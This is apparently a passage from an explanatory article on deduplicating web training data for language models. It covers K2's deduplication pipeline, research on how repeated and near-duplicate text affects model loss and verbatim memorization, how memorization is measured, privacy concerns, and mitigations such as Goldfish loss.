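The first step, a Bloom filter for exact duplicates, cut the number of documents by about 17%, from 48.83 billion to 40.21 billion. That is surprisingly little compared with the 66% in *Olmo 3*, which used a similar number of snapshots, and is probably because the filter searched only parts of the data. *K2-V2* calls this step "local" and gives the filter a capacity of 1 billion documents. A single filter of that size would have filled up early and then rejected nearly everything.

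MinHash then compared documents across the whole collection. The finished web corpus has 6.4 billion documents, so MinHash must have removed more than 80% of what the Bloom filter left. The 17% figure alone greatly understates the duplication in the data.

The team that trained K2, a model with 70 billion parameters, weighted its training documents by how many copies each had. Documents with 2 to 5 copies got a weight of 3, those with up to 100 copies a weight of 5, those with up to 1,000 a weight of 8, and those with more than 1,000 a weight of 10. A page with two copies therefore counts for more than it would have without deduplication, while a page with 5,000 copies counts for far less. The team chose these weights by judgement and from small preliminary experiments, so there is little evidence for these specific values.

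The highest weight is also an odd choice, because clusters that large are mostly legal boilerplate and similar templates, and *Fine PT-PT Web* caps the weight for that kind of text. The choice has little effect, since documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of K2's training data.

A larger source of repetition is a subset of TxT360 that the team selected for quality. It holds 695 billion words but supplied 27% of a training run of about 12 trillion tokens. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the model trained on these pages three or four times on average, and on the remaining web pages about once. Another dataset in the mix repeats many of the selected pages with machine-written questions and answers added at the end. Training on a globally deduplicated corpus can therefore still involve a lot of repetition, although here the developers know which pages are repeated.

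### What leftover repetition costs

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition harms language models. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and drew 10% of the training tokens from repeated documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the number of repeats, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times.

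The damage was greatest between those extremes. At the worst repeat count, the models' loss (prediction error, here on unseen text) was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. The estimated peak for the 344-million-parameter model was about 155 repeats of a set of 4.5 million tokens.

One plausible reason is that a model can memorize a tiny set using little of its capacity, while a large set repeated a few times is still close to ordinary data. A set of intermediate size is big enough to take up much of the model's capacity and repeats often enough for the model to memorize it. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so the peak does not seem to depend on how language models work.

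A few percent of extra loss matters because reducing loss takes a lot of computation. At its worst, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, they would have wasted only about a tenth of the compute, so they must have actively harmed the model. The 67% is a rough estimate because it relies on a three-parameter curve fitted to only six training runs, but the existence of a peak is better supported.

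The most harmful repeat count also fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Extrapolating the trend gives about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is far beyond the models tested, and for 70 billion parameters the formula gives less than one repeat, which makes no sense. Still, the trend is worrying for anyone who tests a deduplication setting on a small model and then trains a large one. The result applies less directly to TxT360, whose makers repeated documents they had reason to think were good.

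For larger models, more texts may also function as duplicates. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 documents, for example by dropping words or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They compared the gradients, the changes that training on each text would make to a model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models they were clearly more similar, so the translation added less to what the model learned from the original.

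Such overlaps also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million deduplicated documents and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour. Similarity rose steadily with corpus size at first, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents. In a corpus of entirely machine-written text, the faster rise began at about 1 million documents.

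They did not show directly that paraphrases or translations harm a large model. The models they trained had at most 344 million parameters, too few to recognise such duplicates, so they used exact repeats instead and describe this as a worst case. When unique data was limited, the smaller models trained normally, but the larger ones fell increasingly behind. Su and colleagues, however, rewrote good documents in several styles to get more training text, and report that this improved benchmark results. Deleting every text that shares its meaning with another looks premature for now.

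### Benchmark scores and privacy

Corpus builders often cite lower memorization as a reason to deduplicate, but they have mostly chosen their settings by other measures. The comparisons behind RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline all rank options by benchmark scores, not by how much training text the models reproduce. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on unseen text, which does not test memorization either.

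Choosing how much to remove for the best benchmark scores can conflict with reducing memorization. Penedo and colleagues kept many copies of long-lived pages in FineWeb because doing so improved scores, and such pages can include staff directories and personal homepages. They masked email addresses and public IP addresses in the released data, but not names or phone numbers. Li and colleagues found that two deduplication methods give nearly equal scores, but the methods may not leave equal amounts of text for a model to memorize.

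A reader who cares about privacy should be cautious when a dataset is described as "deduplicated". They may want to check whether the builder searched for duplicates across snapshots, and how many times the final training run repeats each document. Su and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are unique, so a single pass over it trains a model on each unique text six or seven times on average.

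Developers can also use duplicate counts to pick good documents without repeating them. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* tested this by merging public corpora and keeping one copy of each document that appeared in at least two of them. In Arabic, a model trained on this selection averaged 0.161 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus, ArabicWeb24. But the rule discards good text that only one group collected. About 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents survived deduplication against the other corpora, so the others lacked much of its text.

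## Testing whether the trained model memorizes less

The number of duplicates left in a corpus is only indirect evidence of how much a model will copy from it. To measure copying, researchers test the model itself, ideally comparing it with a second model trained the same way on the data before deduplication. They mostly use three tests, and each can miss memorized text.

### What each test can miss

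To test unprompted generation, researchers generate thousands of texts from the model and search the training data for long matches. This shows how much the model copies when nobody is trying to make it copy. But it misses passages that the model would reproduce only after the right opening words, and a rare passage may never appear in any practical number of samples.

A continuation test gives the model the opening words of a training document. This finds more memorized text, but only in documents that the researchers thought to try. The result also depends on how close a match has to be. If it must be exact, a single changed token makes a memorized passage look forgotten. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, therefore counted the token edits between the model's continuation and the real one. The test can also produce false positives.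 For example, Pythia listed medical abbreviations correctly before it had trained on them.

Membership inference can detect weaker traces of memorization. The simplest test uses the model's loss, which tends to be slightly lower on texts it has trained on. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all the texts, it can be near 0.5 even when the model has memorized a few of them.

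### Copying before and after deduplication

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 deduplicated with MinHash and one on C4 deduplicated with the suffix-array search. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, with every token sampled from the 50 most likely. The table shows the share of generated tokens that fell within a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

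| Training data | Copied after one epoch | Copied after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 after MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 after suffix array | 0.138% | 0.168% |

If every text ran to full length, the one-epoch figures would mean that the original model copied nearly a million tokens and each of the other two copied fewer than 100,000.

The paper's headline result, a tenfold reduction, holds for one epoch (10 times for MinHash and 14 for the suffix array). After two epochs, it falls to about sixfold for MinHash and ninefold for the suffix array. Part of the change comes from the model trained on the original data, which oddly copied less after more training. But even if that model had stayed at its one-epoch rate of 1.926%, the MinHash reduction would have shrunk to about sevenfold, because the deduplicated model copied more. This makes sense, since a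 second epoch repeats every passage. There was only one model of this size per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In the continuation test, Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a document and counted the output as copied if its edit similarity to the real continuation was above 0.8. The original model copied the continuation more than 40% of the time when the prompts came from duplicated training documents. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied more often from these prompts than from prompts from unique documents. Lee and colleagues suggest stricter deduplication may be necessary, although templated text may also be easy to continue without being memorized.

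Deduplication did little harm to the models' general ability to predict text. All the models had similar perplexity on validation documents with no near-duplicate in C4, but the deduplicated models did noticeably worse on documents that had one, as expected if they had memorized less. Suffix-array deduplication improved the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point.

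Lee and colleagues also examined models released by other groups. In about 200,000 outputs from the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B, more than 5% of the tokens belonged to 50-token matches with its training data. For the largest Grover model, the figure was 1.38%. Both percentages include any copied text, whether it is an advert, a famous quotation or a phone number, so they don't measure how harmful the copying is.

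### How memorization grows with the number of copies

Memorization rises steeply with repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence present 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one present once. If the rate follows a power law, it grows with about the cube of the count, so models would generate a sequence present twice about eight times as often as one present once. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorized text did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates.

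*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) reported slower growth, with the share of sequences that a model completes correctly rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. The two results are compatible because a model may complete only a few more sequences correctly while generating each sequence far more often.

In studies of naturally occurring duplicates, memorized text is hard to distinguish from text that is simply easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random how often each text would appear. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into DCLM-Baseline, the Common Crawl corpus that Li and colleagues had deduplicated with a Bloom filter. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents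 that overlapped with the inserted texts.

The texts with zero copies provide a fair comparison for membership inference. An earlier benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, so a test could distinguish many of them by date alone. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss test on models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
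|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test is close to useless for texts inserted only once. Even on a control model that had seen none of the inserted texts, it scored 0.52 for the book passages in the one-copy group, so the 0.54 may be mostly noise. This is good evidence for reducing duplicates to a single copy, at least for models of this size. But the larger model's score for book passages at 16 copies matches the smaller model's at 64. Many current models are far larger than either, so a number of copies that looks safe in a small test model may not be safe in the final one.

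The amount of memorization detected also depends on the test. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but verbatim continuation began to increase only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew the rest of the text could pick out a missing detail almost every time, while an attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

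### Larger corpora and earlier placement

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus as well as deduplicating. When they inserted the same text into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less at a given number of copies in nearly all the tests.

In that experiment, the number of copies stayed fixed while the corpus grew. But a developer who adds Common Crawl snapshots to a corpus will usually add more copies of the same pages too. Without deduplication across snapshots, a page that stays online for a long time may make up as large a share of the bigger corpus as of the smaller one, so the added text would do little to reduce memorization of that page.

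Developers can also place sensitive text early in training. In models with 1 billion parameters, text inserted only during the first quarter of training was no longer memorized at the end, while text inserted only during the last quarter was memorized more than text spread throughout. The developer has to know which texts are sensitive and find all their copies, because a later copy can cause the model to memorize the text again. A developer who can do that could usually delete the extra copies instead.

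A model may also retain text that it seems to have forgotten. Duan and colleagues followed passages from early in the training of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber-7B. Some passages that a model failed to reproduce at one point could be reproduced later, although the model had not seen them again. Adding a little random noise to the model's parameters, with 200 attempts per passage, could also recover such passages, but it did not recover passages the model had never seen. Placing text early in training may therefore make some of it harder to extract without removing it from the model.

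### What fuzzy duplicates add

After suffix-array deduplication, no run of 50 tokens should occur twice in the training data, yet Lee and colleagues' model still copied some runs of that length. Fuzzy duplicates probably explain part of this. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much fuzzy duplicates contribute to memorization compared with exact copies.

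Researchers generated 100-token passages, hid some of them in a set of public-domain books and trained existing models further on those books. Each hidden passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. The researchers then looked up how many exact copies would have produced the same membership-inference score. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens changed, it was 6.36 copies. One of those is the original, so each of the nine altered versions counted for about 0.60 of an exact copy, or (6.36 − 1)/9.

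The value, averaged over repeated runs, was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the four models tested. With half the tokens changed, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting one random token after every 20 left it at 0.83, although a search for 50-token repeats would find nothing. Fuzzy duplicates also made it easier to extract the original passage with a prompt, so the effect is not limited to membership inference.

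Shilov and colleagues then looked for such duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus that had already gone through MinHash. They picked 100 sequences, each 100 tokens long and with about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each also had some 3,000 fuzzy duplicates within an edit distance of 10, meaning that at most 10 token changes separate the two texts. (The paper's main text describes the distance in characters, but the methods section uses tokens.)

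Each of those 3,000 fuzzy duplicates has 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, so together they have the effect of 1,800 to 1,950 exact copies. With the 1,000 actual exact copies, the total would be 2,800 to 2,950. A search for exact copies of the whole sequence would miss the text responsible for about two-thirds of that effect.

This sum is rough for several reasons:

- The researchers scanned only 5% of SlimPajama and scaled up the count.
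- The values of 0.60 to 0.65 apply to passages with exactly 10 changes. Many of the 3,000 have fewer and should count for more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with real duplicates from SlimPajama at distances of 1 to 10, the value was 0.71.
- They measured the equivalence with ten versions of each passage. After a thousand exact copies, a model may have little left to learn from another copy of any kind.

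The sequences are also unusual because the researchers chose ones that were heavily repeated. The fuzzy duplicates they found include software licences and Wikipedia articles that use one template to describe French communes. So the sum shouldn't be applied to an ordinary page.

A 50-token suffix-array search would remove many of the closest fuzzy duplicates, but Shilov and colleagues estimate that an average of 2,500 per sequence would remain within a distance of 20, and 6,000 within 30. Searching for 20-token repeats would remove more of these duplicates, but also more useful text.

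A paraphrase had 0.13 to 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy, and the effect was larger when it shared more words with the original. To reduce verbatim memorization, looser word matching therefore seems more promising than deleting texts with similar meanings. For personal facts, however, Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases of biographies was better at supplying details from a name alone than one trained on exact repeats, at least when there were many copies.

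Removing the exact source of a passage may not stop a model from completing it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted the training texts that a model had completed word for word and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed some of them, partly because near-duplicates and shorter overlapping passages remained in the data. A correct continuation is therefore weak evidence that the exact document was in the training set.

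### Is text that occurs once a risk?

Duan and colleagues found that repeated sequences make up most of what models memorize, but that models also retain some complex sequences they have seen only once. This would seriously limit what deduplication can achieve, since it leaves one copy of each text in the training data.

It is hard to be sure that these sequences occurred only once. The researchers excluded any sequence that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example, but a fuzzy duplicate with a change every 20 tokens would pass that check. Two of their printed examples, a chat bot's reply telling Spanish speakers which Ubuntu help channel to join and a blog disclaimer, look like text that occurs in many slightly different versions. The study shows that a model can memorize text that has no long exact duplicate in the training data, but not that one exposure is enough. The vast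 majority of the sequences were not memorized.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call the verbatim regurgitation of pre-training data "overrated" as a privacy threat, especially for text that a model was trained on fewer than four times. They argue that huge, varied corpora and few epochs give a model little opportunity to memorize rare text. Deduplicating Common Crawl does not address their greater worry, fine-tuning, where developers train a model further on smaller and often more private datasets for more epochs.

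The near-chance results for single copies support Mireshghallah and Li's view of rare text, but sensitive text on the web isn't always rare. They themselves cite a search of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. They also play down the copyright risk, but Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Llama 3.1 70B, a widely used model, had memorized the first Harry Potter book almost in full.

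### Changing the training loss

Developers can also make a model less likely to memorize the copies that deduplication leaves behind. The Swiss AI Initiative did this with Goldfish loss when training Apertus (2025), a family of open models. The model reads every token in a passage, but the training loss omits a small fraction of them, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the omitted tokens and is likely to diverge from the original. The developers report that this strongly suppressed verbatim recall while preserving benchmark performance.

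Goldfish loss chooses which tokens to skip in the training loss by hashing the tokens just before them, so it skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If it skipped tokens at random, the model could eventually learn the whole text from several copies. This can still happen with fuzzy duplicates, because a changed word alters the hashes just after it and so changes which tokens are skipped. Goldfish loss should therefore work best on exact duplicates, which are also the easiest to remove before training.
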